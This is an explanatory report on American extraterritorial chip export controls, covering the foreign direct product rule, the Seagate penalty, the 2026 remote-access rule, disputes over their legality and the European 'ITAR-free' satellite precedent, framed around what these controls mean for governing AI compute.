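# Extraterritorial chip controls and the supply chains built to avoid them

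## What are extraterritorial chip controls, and why do they matter for overseeing AI?

An extraterritorial chip control is one country's rule on sales of computer chips, or the machines that make them, between parties outside its territory. The United States is the main country to use such rules. For instance, a Japanese toolmaker may need the US government's permission to ship a machine to a factory in China if it built the machine with American equipment, software or chips. The rules have force because hardly anyone can make an advanced chip without using American technology at some stage.

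Extraterritorial chip controls rely on foreign firms' dependence on American technology, but they may also weaken it. Firms that lose sales, or fear losing them, have a reason to look for other suppliers, as European satellite makers did when American arms rules covered their parts. In *Preserving the Chokepoints*, a 2022 brief on chipmaking equipment from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, Andre Barbe and Will Hunt wrote that extraterritorial controls can stop shipments in the short run but "create incentives to design out U.S.-origin technologies over the long run". McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to Congress by a former White House official who favours tighter controls, doubts that the incentive can achieve much. To escape the broadest American rule, a toolmaker would have to remove American technology from the entire chip supply chain, which he calls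 "effectively impossible" and says only China is attempting. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because firms can have a reason to replace American technology without being able to do so. It is unclear how long replacing it will remain this difficult.

Chip controls matter for AI oversight because developers train frontier models, the most capable of their time, on thousands of specialised chips running together. Many oversight proposals start from those chips. If buyers could get them from a supply chain free of American technology, the US government would lose a way to block sales, and probably some of its ability to notice who is training which models.

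### What a licence controls

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale or set of sales. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which transactions in commercial technology need one. A sale that needs a licence may still be allowed. BIS may presume approval or denial, or judge each application on its merits, and its policy can change quickly. In 2025 it began to require a licence for Nvidia's H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. That August it approved the H20 and a rival chip from AMD for sale in China, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

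Controls differ in what triggers the licence requirement. A country control covers a specified item for every buyer in a country. For example, no Chinese firm can buy the most advanced American etching machines without a licence. A company control covers a wide range of items for one named buyer. The main tool for this is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which sales need a licence, of which Huawei is the best known. An end-use control depends on what the buyer plans to do with the item. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of a machine that needs a licence because BIS suspects the importer will use it to make advanced chips. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, treat controls on services as a separate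 category. American service controls stop US citizens and firms from maintaining machines at advanced Chinese plants.

Each type of control leaves a different gap. A country control depends on technical specifications, so a seller can redesign the product to avoid it. When BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 in October 2022, the company slowed the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. A company control covers only the companies on the list. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers. End-use controls depend on what the seller knows, and BIS inspectors need permission from the Chinese authorities to check a plant in China.

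### One chip, from design to data centre

AI processors of the kind Nvidia sells are first designed in the United States, where engineers use specialised software to lay out billions of transistors. American firms lead in both chip design and design software, although *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, finds that their share is slowly declining.

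A factory then needs machines to turn the design into a chip. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of tools, which deposit material on a thin silicon wafer, print patterns on it, etch parts away and inspect the result. According to McGuire, five companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for this equipment: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns and can cost nearly $400 million each. Even ASML and Tokyo Electron rely on some components that only American firms produce.

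Fabrication happens mostly in Taiwan. TSMC, a contract manufacturer based there, has about 90 percent of the world's advanced capacity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, estimates that two or three plants support the process used for most AI chips. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make HBM. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes all three as effectively sold out and projects that the shortage will last through 2027.

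TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into one unit. The steps follow a fairly rigid order. Epoch AI estimates that the processor is fabricated about 16 weeks before shipment and packaged about eight weeks before, by which time the memory has been bought. The finished chips go into servers, which are then installed in data centres. Outside China, the American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in renting out that computing power.

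The United States is strongest at the two ends of the chain and in the tools, while the most important factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. An ordinary export rule could stop Nvidia from shipping to a Chinese buyer, but it could not stop TSMC from making a chip that Huawei had designed. BIS addressed this in 2020 by extending its licence requirement to any firm, anywhere, that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. Ordinary rules are also hard to apply to American companies' foreign plants. CSET reported in 2022 that Applied Materials did about half its manufacturing in Singapore, and that the three largest American toolmakers had told investors they could move production for blacklisted Chinese customers overseas if necessary.

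### Why chips are easier to govern than software

Compute governance means governing AI development through control over AI chips and data centres, or knowledge of them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the standard case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They compare computing power with the other ingredients of AI, chiefly data, algorithms and skilled people, and find four properties that make it easier to regulate.

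Large clusters of AI chips are detectable. One cluster held 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each eight-chip system draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A facility like that requires permits and a large power connection, and it usually shows up in satellite images. But most large data centres do little AI work, and satellite images don't show what model is being trained inside.

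Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. A developer has to own hardware or rent it to run a calculation, and the owner can disconnect a customer. Published algorithms are not excludable, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

The third property is that computing power is quantifiable in a way that a research team's talent is not. Regulators can count chips and look up their speed. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Regulators can also calculate how long a given number of chips would take to train a model. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that a training run achieves 30 percent of that peak. At that rate,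 20,000 H100s would need about 195 days to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government.

Finally, the chips come from a concentrated supply chain, which supports the other three properties. Because few companies design the chips and even fewer factories make them, a government can learn how many exist and where they went, and can withhold them. Losing that concentration would weaken some of these properties more than others. A cluster of wholly Chinese-made chips would still draw tens of megawatts and could still be visible from above, but the US government would find it much harder to count the chips and could not refuse to supply them.

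Sastry and colleagues add that better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Compute governance therefore works best for frontier systems, whose developers keep using more computing power, and becomes less effective for older capabilities as they require less.

### Denying computing power and knowing who uses it

Governments can want two things from chip controls: denial, which means keeping computing power from a country, company or project, and visibility, which means knowing who has computing power and what they do with it. A customs seizure denies somebody chips but gives little information about anyone's models, while a registry of chips, or a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, gives governments information without denying anyone computing power.

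Export controls aim mostly to deny access to chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they assume that someone can check who is using a chip and for what after it is sold, detect shipments through third countries, and prevent restricted firms from getting equivalent computing power through the cloud. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, divide the verification needed into checks on where a chip is, who is using it, and for what purpose. Passing one check doesn't guarantee passing the others, since a chip can be in the building named on its licence and still serve a customer who isn't.

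Some proposals prioritize monitoring. The draft treaty would let its members trade AI chips with a presumption of approval, because those chips would stay monitored. The presumption would not cover chipmaking equipment.

Denying China AI chips can also make its AI development harder to monitor later. Sastry and colleagues warn that cutting China off strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. They thought this would be extremely hard, but that it could eventually create two separate supply chains and reduce the ability to govern AI through computing power. On this argument, a policy that keeps chips from a rival for ten years might end with the rival's largest training runs on hardware that no outsider has counted. The warning is a forecast from early 2024 rather than a finding, and China was seeking self-sufficiency in chips well before the 2022 controls.

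### Five responses to a control

Firms and governments that face a control can respond in several ways, which affect denial and visibility differently. In the CSIS series, Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch distinguish two of these responses, designing out and designing around. Their definitions are useful, but the series' warnings about lost American business call for some caution because Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers with sales at stake, funded the work.

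To *design out* a supplier means to replace its component or tool with a comparable one from elsewhere. Reinsch and colleagues describe Chinese chip plants replacing American machines with ones from China or third countries. The American firm loses the sale and a source of information about what the plant is doing.

*Designing around* a control means reaching the same performance by a technical route that doesn't need the restricted item. China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, but according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, Chinese chipmakers are beginning to produce near-frontier chips on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. This method costs more and yields fewer good chips. It also leaves China far from independent, because it imports the DUV machines, mostly from ASML.

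*Backfill* occurs when firms in third countries make the sales that the controlling country has barred. McGuire cites a congressional investigation which found that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from Chinese customers off limits to American firms more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by only half. If a Chinese plant designs out an American supplier by buying from a Japanese one, the same purchase is also backfill.

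*Diversion* is the delivery of controlled goods to a buyer or country for which they were not licensed. On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips through mobile networks, summarises the indictment, which alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore under false paperwork. In a case like this both aims fail, because the chips arrive and the records name the wrong user. Investigators in such cases have had to reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

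The remaining response is *renting computing power abroad*. A Chinese company rents chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre and sends its work over the internet, so nothing controlled crosses the Chinese border. BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to stop firms from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 at 16 bits, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

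Renting lets customers get around controls meant to deny them chips, but regulators may still be able to monitor their use, because the data centre's owner knows which account is using how many chips and for how long. The new rule's effect on this oversight will depend on how BIS applies it. BIS would learn who is renting if it granted licences with reporting conditions. Refusing licences would push some of the same customers towards smuggled or Chinese-made chips, about which BIS would know less.

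## How do American rules reach chips and tools made in other countries?

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, apply to everything in the United States and to American-made goods wherever they are. They also apply to foreign-made goods on two main grounds. A foreign machine falls under the EAR if controlled American parts make up enough of its value. Under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), the EAR can also cover a product made using American technology, even if it contains no American parts.

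The FDPR can bring a foreign-made chip under the EAR, but a separate control determines whether its sale needs a licence. For example, TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 in Taiwan, and the FDPR brings the chip under American law when it is shipped from there to Malaysia. BIS can tighten or relax the licence requirement for that shipment without changing the FDPR.

### The three conditions

The FDPR is a family of rules, each written for a particular technology or group of buyers. Each rule covers foreign-made products that meet its conditions on what the product is, how it was made, and where or to whom it is going.

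The product condition usually relies on BIS's Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs). Sensitive commercial goods have their own ECCNs, while most consumer goods fall into a catch-all category, EAR99. Some versions of the FDPR cover only a few ECCNs. The version for Huawei has no product condition, so it can apply to a phone charger as well as a processor.

BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, a set of official questions and answers, explains two ways a product can meet the production condition in the Huawei version of the rule. The product can come directly from specified American technology or software, such as a chip laid out with American design software. Or it can come from a plant with at least one "major component" that is itself the product of American technology. The term covers any equipment essential to production, including machines that only test the product. Because hardly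 any chip factory runs without American tools, nearly every advanced chip meets this condition.

The destination condition may name a country or a company. For Huawei, it covers sales to Huawei itself and sales through an intermediary if Huawei is the end user or the product will go into a component that Huawei ordered. It applies only if the seller knows of Huawei's role, but the EAR treat awareness of a high probability as knowledge. BIS also applies the condition to unfinished goods, so a company that makes silicon wafers needs a licence to send them to another factory if it knows that the finished chips are for Huawei.

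### Seagate's disk drives

In April 2023 BIS imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate, a hard disk drive maker run from California, for selling drives to Huawei that Seagate had made entirely outside the United States. According to Compliance Chief 360's *BIS Hits Seagate with Record Penalty for Violating Export Ban*, BIS alleged that Seagate companies in California and Singapore arranged 429 shipments of over 7.4 million drives, worth more than $1.1 billion, between August 2020 and September 2021.

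The Huawei rule applies to any type of product, so it could cover Seagate's drives even though they were ordinary EAR99 goods that the company could sell almost anywhere. Nobody disputed that Huawei was the customer, so the case depended on how Seagate had made the drives.

Seagate's plants in China, Northern Ireland, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand used another company's laser system to find defects on disk surfaces, according to Paul, Weiss' *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate for Export Control Violations*. The system had an ECCN specified in the Huawei rule, and BIS judged it essential to production. Its use was enough to bring the drives under the rule, even though no part of the system ended up in them.

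BIS said that Seagate had misread the rule by examining only the last stage of manufacturing instead of the whole process. Seagate's reading would let a manufacturer escape the rule and sell to Huawei by switching only the final step to equipment free of American technology, while BIS's interpretation would require it to replace every covered machine on the production line.

No court has ruled on which reading is right, because Seagate settled. Six months before the settlement, the company told investors that its drives were not subject to the EAR and that it believed it had complied with the law, Export Compliance Daily reported. Its only two competitors had both stopped supplying Huawei, so they had evidently read the rule more cautiously.

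The penalty, which BIS (2023) called the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history, was more than twice Seagate's estimated profit on the sales. BIS also required several years of audits and imposed a suspended five-year order denying Seagate export privileges, according to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Imposes $300M Fine Largest Penalty Ever Against Seagate for Violating Huawei* (2023). BIS could activate that order if Seagate broke the terms. The case shows that BIS will enforce the rule over goods made abroad. It is weaker evidence that BIS can enforce the rule against foreign companies, because Seagate has its main offices in California and could hardly ignore an American regulator.

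### Counting American content

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. The threshold is 25 percent for most destinations, including China, and 10 percent for a few heavily embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. The manufacturer counts only the American parts, software and technology that would need a licence if shipped alone to the same destination.

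If a European toolmaker sells a Chinese plant a $100 million machine containing $30 million of controlled American parts, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply. If the toolmaker replaces $6 million of those parts with German ones, the American share drops to 24 percent and this ground for American control no longer applies. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) does not depend on the share of American parts. Seagate could have removed every American component from its drives and the rule would still have applied, because the inspection machines would still have been in its factories.

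BIS can also set the de minimis limit at zero for particular goods. A single controlled American part then brings the whole product under the EAR, however small its share of the value. This is known as the see-through rule, and American arms regulations applied it to satellites. BIS has used versions of it for certain lithography machines since 2023, for many more chipmaking tools since 2024 and for AI chips in certain data centres since November 2026.

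### From Cold War goods to Huawei

The United States adopted the first FDPR in 1959 to stop sensitive goods from reaching its Cold War adversaries through foreign factories. It covered products that already required strict national-security controls, and for about sixty years it caused little controversy. The table compares its present form with the later versions that matter most for chips.

| Version | Product | Production | Destination |
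|---|---|---|---|
| National security (from 1959) | Goods controlled for national-security reasons | Specified American technology, or a plant built with it | Listed countries, including China |
| Huawei, "footnote 1" (2020) | Any product | Specified American technology, or equipment based on it | Any transaction involving a listed Huawei company |
| Advanced computing (2022) | AI chips above set performance levels, and HBM since 2024 | Specified American technology, or equipment based on it | First China, later worldwide |
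| "Footnote 5" (2024) | Many kinds of chipmaking tool | As above, or the tool contains a chip made with such equipment | Named Chinese chipmakers and related firms |
| Chipmaking equipment (2024) | Selected advanced tools | As above, or the tool contains a chip made with such equipment | China and other countries under American arms embargoes |

The footnotes in the table are marks that BIS puts beside certain companies on the Entity List. An ordinary listing restricts goods already under the EAR, and a footnote extends the restriction to foreign-made goods that would otherwise be outside the EAR.

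BIS wrote the Huawei version of the rule in two stages. In May 2020 it covered chips that Huawei designed and a foreign factory made with American equipment. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by someone else, so in August BIS removed the design requirement and extended the rule to any product that a foreign factory made with American equipment. BIS presumes that it will deny a licence, except for items that can support only telecoms equipment below the 5G level, which it considers case by case.

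The Huawei version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) was the largest change in the rule's history. Until 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the rule to control products it considered dangerous. The Huawei version restricts sales to a particular buyer, even of products that BIS lets the same manufacturer sell to almost everyone else.

### AI chips in 2022 and chipmaking tools in 2024

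The advanced-computing rule of October 2022 again applied only to certain products, namely chips above a performance threshold that were going to China, whoever the buyer was. The same package created "footnote 4", which covered a broader range of products for Chinese organisations involved in supercomputing.

BIS revised the package a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. The revision stopped using the speed of the links between chips as a criterion. Nvidia had slowed those links to create the A800 and H800, so the change brought both chips under control. BIS instead used total processing performance (TPP) and required a licence for data-centre chips scoring 4,800 or more. It also began requiring licences when companies with Chinese headquarters or parents bought such chips through subsidiaries elsewhere.

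In October 2023 BIS also applied footnote 4 to two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a foundry making chips for any of them now needs a licence before sending the chips back. The designers therefore lost ready access to the factories that could make their best products.

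In December 2024, BIS added two versions of the FDPR that cover chipmaking tools, according to the law firm Covington. One covers selected advanced tools going to China or another arms-embargoed country. The other covers a much wider range of tools going to companies with a "footnote 5" mark. Sixteen companies initially had this mark, including affiliates of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

Under both versions, a foreign tool also meets the production condition if it contains a chip from a factory that used American equipment. For example, a Korean etching machine can fall under American law if the factory that made its cheap controller chip had one covered American machine on its line. Almost every modern tool contains a chip, so BIS told exporters to treat even one chip as a warning sign that the rule applies. This is why McGuire thinks a toolmaker would have to remove American technology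 from the entire chip supply chain to escape the rule. Changing its own parts suppliers would not be enough, because the parts contain chips from other factories.

BIS also removed the de minimis limit for these tools. A tool that contains a controlled American-made chip falls under the EAR when it goes to the specified destinations, whatever the chip cost.

The rules then exempt many allied exporters. An exporter needs no American licence to ship the selected advanced tools from a country that is on an approved list or has equivalent controls, unless the exporter has a Chinese parent company. The list includes Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. The terms for footnote 5 companies depend on the tool, the country of shipment and sometimes the location of the exporter's parent company, and they also exempt most sales from Japan and the Netherlands.

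ASML and Tokyo Electron therefore mainly follow their own governments' rules on sales that an American competitor cannot make. The exemption avoided a direct clash with the two allies that matter most in chipmaking equipment, and it rewarded countries for adopting controls like the American ones. It also left room, where Dutch or Japanese law is looser than American law, for the backfill that McGuire complains of.

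The December 2024 rules also extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS set the threshold low enough to cover every HBM stack then in production, and it reviews license applications for sales to Chinese buyers with a presumption of denial. Because SK Hynix and Samsung make their memory with American equipment, the advanced-computing FDPR applies to their sales too.

### Rules that BIS repealed, reinterpreted or suspended

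The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to govern AI chips worldwide. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) summarises its global licence requirement for advanced chips and its controls on closed model weights, the numerical parameters that an AI model's developer keeps private. Eighteen allies and partners would have had almost unrestricted access to chips, while most other countries would have faced limits on quantity. The rule also applied the logic of the FDPR to models, so weights produced abroad could come under American law if the developer had trained the model on American chips.

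Companies were to comply with the Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. After objections from industry and allied governments, BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The rule was not repealed for another eighteen months, which caused some confusion about which requirements still applied. In June 2026 BIS had to confirm that Chinese-headquartered companies still needed licences for advanced chips anywhere in the world, because that requirement predated the rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) sets out the reasoning. BIS repealed the rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope of the FDPR for advanced chips.

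On the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, BIS published guidance on Huawei's Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. It warned that Huawei had probably designed them with American software, or had them made with American equipment, without the necessary licence. The EAR forbid people to buy, use, finance or service an item if they know that someone broke the rules in producing or selling it. A Malaysian data centre that installed Ascend chips could therefore be breaking American law, even though a Chinese firm made and sold them. BIS at first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated the rules, then changed the wording to say only that it risked violating them.

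The guidance applies the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) about as broadly as possible. A customer that switches to a Chinese supplier to avoid American controls may find that the Chinese product is subject to them too. This is true only while Chinese factories depend on American tools and software, and it gives those factories another reason to stop using them.

BIS had long treated companies on the Entity List as legally separate from their subsidiaries, so a listed firm could trade through a subsidiary that wasn't on the list. The Affiliates Rule, published on 30 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any company in which one or more listed firms together owned at least 50 percent. It would have covered tens of thousands more companies, and the FDPR would also have applied to those whose owners were marked by a footnote on the list.

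The Affiliates Rule is not in force. BIS suspended it in November 2025, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, while China held back new restrictions on rare-earth metals. The suspension was to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will apply from that date.

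BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, also loosened licensing by moving certain chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The American rules still had the same legal reach, but BIS became more willing to approve some of the sales they covered.

### Data centres with Chinese customers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully make remote use of chips it was not allowed to buy. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that American controls therefore did not stop data centres from serving customers in countries to which the hardware could not be exported.

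BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts remote access by controlling the chips. The cloud service itself remains outside the definition of an export. The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. China is the most important of these countries. BIS reviews applications case by case.

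"Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s. It takes about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which score around 36,000 each, to reach the same total. An H100's score is the same at 8 bits as at 16 because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

The threshold is low compared with what frontier training needs. At the 30 percent efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume, 760 H100s would take about 14 years to perform 10^26 operations and would draw roughly one megawatt, excluding cooling. A Chinese developer below the threshold could still adapt existing models or serve them to users, but could not train a frontier model in one such data centre quickly enough to be useful.

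It also cannot simply spread the work over several small sites. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a single system. Operators with many sites may therefore need to separate the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. The firm considers the threshold and how BIS adds sites together to be key questions for public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

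The rule continues to apply after the sale. Under the EAR, an "in-country transfer" includes a change in who uses an item or what they use it for, even if the item never moves. A data centre that bought chips for European customers and rented them to a Chinese developer a year later would need a licence for the change, whether or not it took part in the original export. Centres that were already above the threshold when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable.

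The control has no de minimis exception, so an operator cannot avoid it by installing American chips in a foreign-made server and pointing to the small American share of the server's value. BIS did exempt commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users.

Another part of the rule applies to whole countries. Advanced chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have an unusually high risk of diversion, whether or not the buyer has Chinese customers. A Malaysian company buying chips for Malaysian hospitals needs a licence, but an American company building in Malaysia doesn't if the supplier meets reporting requirements. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list, and BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter export controls against governments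 that tolerate evasion.

The rule also makes it harder for chip designers to hide what they are ordering. Foundries and packaging firms already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted data-centre processor unless certain evidence showed otherwise. BIS now accepts fewer kinds of evidence, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A Chinese company will find it harder to order restricted chips through a firm in a third country.

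### The dispute over legality

States normally make law for their own territory and their own citizens, so an American rule on a sale between a Korean manufacturer and a Chinese buyer needs another basis in international law. The United States relies mainly on the protective principle, under which a state may regulate foreigners' conduct abroad if that conduct threatens its security. Trade treaties contain a similar exception. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests".

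Critics accept that this can justify blocking the sale of a missile part, or even all sales to a missile factory. They object to the Entity List versions of the FDPR, which now apply to hundreds of companies and have few limits on which products they cover. BIS allows manufacturers to sell a games console or an old laptop nearly anywhere, and critics doubt that the same item becomes a security threat when a commercial firm on the list buys it. They say that BIS could control the product itself if it thought the product was dangerous.

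Critics also question the American government's good faith. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization panel held that members may generally define their own security interests but may not relabel trade interests as security. Critics see the suspension of the Affiliates Rule as an example of this, because the United States gave up a supposed security measure in return for access to rare earths. The same criticism could apply to the 2025 arrangement that allowed H20 sales to China for 15 percent of the proceeds.

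The government's first defence is that international tribunals rarely second-guess a state's judgment of its own security. A government may also reasonably trade one security interest for another, and rare earths go into weapons as well as cars. Controls aimed at particular buyers have reason to cover a broad range of products, since a company that supplies an army can use ordinary computers and a listed firm can pass goods to others. For AI chips, BIS argues more specifically that large amounts of computing power can be used to train models that help to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

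The objection that the security rationale is a pretext is much weaker against the advanced-computing rules than against the Huawei rule, which BIS enforced against Seagate. The advanced-computing rules cover only chips and memory above stated performance levels, and BIS has explained why it thinks those products are dangerous. Someone can disagree with that explanation without thinking it is a pretext. The rules that matter most for overseeing AI are therefore easier to defend legally than the Huawei rule.

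Critics also question whether American law authorises these rules. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows controls on items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether an American or a foreigner is selling them. Critics argue that this phrase covers only items already under US jurisdiction, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot extend that jurisdiction by writing a new foreign direct product rule (FDPR). They add that the Act calls for unilateral controls to be limited to specific security and foreign policy interests. The Supreme Court's *Charming Betsy* decision of 1804 also favours reading statutes to agree with international law where possible. In BIS's favour, the Act expressly mentions foreign persons and re-exports, and it gives BIS broad power to take other actions necessary to carry it out.

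Courts may never settle whether these rules are lawful. The United States no longer accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. It has also blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which therefore cannot hear cases, so a losing government can stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. Companies have limited recourse in American courts. They can argue that BIS has plainly exceeded its powers, but a federal appeals court has compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass". The same court read BIS's powers broadly in 2022, when it refused to suspend a Chinese textile company's place on the Entity List.

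Foreign firms are unlikely to overturn the rules, and most comply. A company with no property in the United States could refuse to pay a fine, but BIS could then put it on the Entity List and cut off its American parts, software and servicing. How much that would hurt depends on whether the company has found other suppliers.

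## What happened when European firms built satellites without American parts?

From 2002 until about 2013, the French company Alcatel Space and its successors sold communications satellites that they described as "ITAR-free". The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are the U.S. State Department's export rules for military goods, and at the time they covered nearly every American satellite part. A satellite with no such parts could fly on a Chinese rocket without U.S. government permission.

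These satellites became a common example of an export control that harmed the country imposing it. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) argues that people often overstate their effect, and much of the evidence supports this. Alcatel's best-known model turned out to contain American chips that ITAR covered, and American manufacturers regained their share of the world market while ITAR still applied. But European public agencies paid to replace American parts, and European suppliers were still advertising ITAR-free components in 2016.

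### Two failed launches and a change in the law

American law has treated commercial satellites as military goods for most of the time since 1976, though not always strictly. The Reagan administration let American companies use European rockets from 1984 and agreed to Chinese launches in 1988. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown, Congress required a presidential waiver for each Chinese launch. Presidents kept granting them, and Chinese rockets carried nine American satellites before 1996. That year the Clinton administration finished moving communications satellites to the Commerce Department, whose licences were easier to get.

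In 1995 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying a Hughes satellite failed, and a year later another failed carrying Intelsat 708, a Space Systems/Loral satellite. An insurance broker then wanted an explanation of the second failure before it would insure more launches. The Chinese launch company set up a review committee that included engineers from Loral and Hughes. They disputed the Chinese diagnosis, named two other possible faults and recommended more tests. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), a study of the American space industry, the Defense Department concluded that the committee had very likely led China to the real cause.

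The Commerce Department had approved the companies' work, but it had authority only over the satellites. Advice about a rocket still needed the State Department's permission because it might also help China build missiles. *The Global Impact of ITAR on the For-Profit and Non-Profit Space Communities* (Dwyer, Gettliffe and colleagues, 2012) reports that Loral later paid $20 million over the affair, and that Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, paid $32 million.

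Several members of Congress blamed the looser satellite rules. Congress passed the law returning satellites to ITAR in 1998, while it was still hearing the allegations, and the change took effect on 15 March 1999. Later official accounts describe the change as a response to the Cox Report, from a congressional investigation into China's acquisition of American technology, but that report came out in 1999, after the law had passed.

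ITAR then covered everything from a complete satellite to its nuts, bolts and screws, as the Office of Space Commerce and Federal Aviation Administration's *Introduction to U.S. Export Controls for the Commercial Space Industry* (2017) explains. Under ITAR's see-through rule, one American chip gave the State Department a say over where a French satellite could go, and the department would not let it go to China.

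Dealing with allies became slower too. An American company needed the State Department's approval before it could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, and the average wait for approval rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. Arranging insurance could also require approval, because most satellite insurers worked from London.

### What Alcatel sold and what Europe had to replace

In 2002 Alcatel Space began advertising a satellite without ITAR parts. Three years later Alcatel and the Italian group Finmeccanica combined their space businesses as Alcatel Alenia Space, which later became Thales Alenia Space. On 12 April 2005 a Chinese rocket launched the first satellite from the ITAR-free line. European governments did not object, because they did not share the American view that China should stay out of the commercial launch market.

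Sales were modest. The trade newspaper SpaceNews reported that by the late 2000s the company had sold two complete satellites for launch on Chinese rockets, along with several payloads (the communications equipment a satellite carries). Some European satellite builders thought avoiding ITAR gave them only a minor advantage. The European launch company Arianespace may have gained more, because the American rules kept Chinese rockets from competing for most satellites.

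European companies already knew how to build a large satellite, but they lacked a full set of specialised components. One example is the SED-26 star tracker, which works out which way a satellite is pointing from the positions of the stars. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that the tracker was redesigned after the European Space Agency (ESA) spent a year studying the effects of ITAR. The new version had no American components and used French ones to detect and correct errors.

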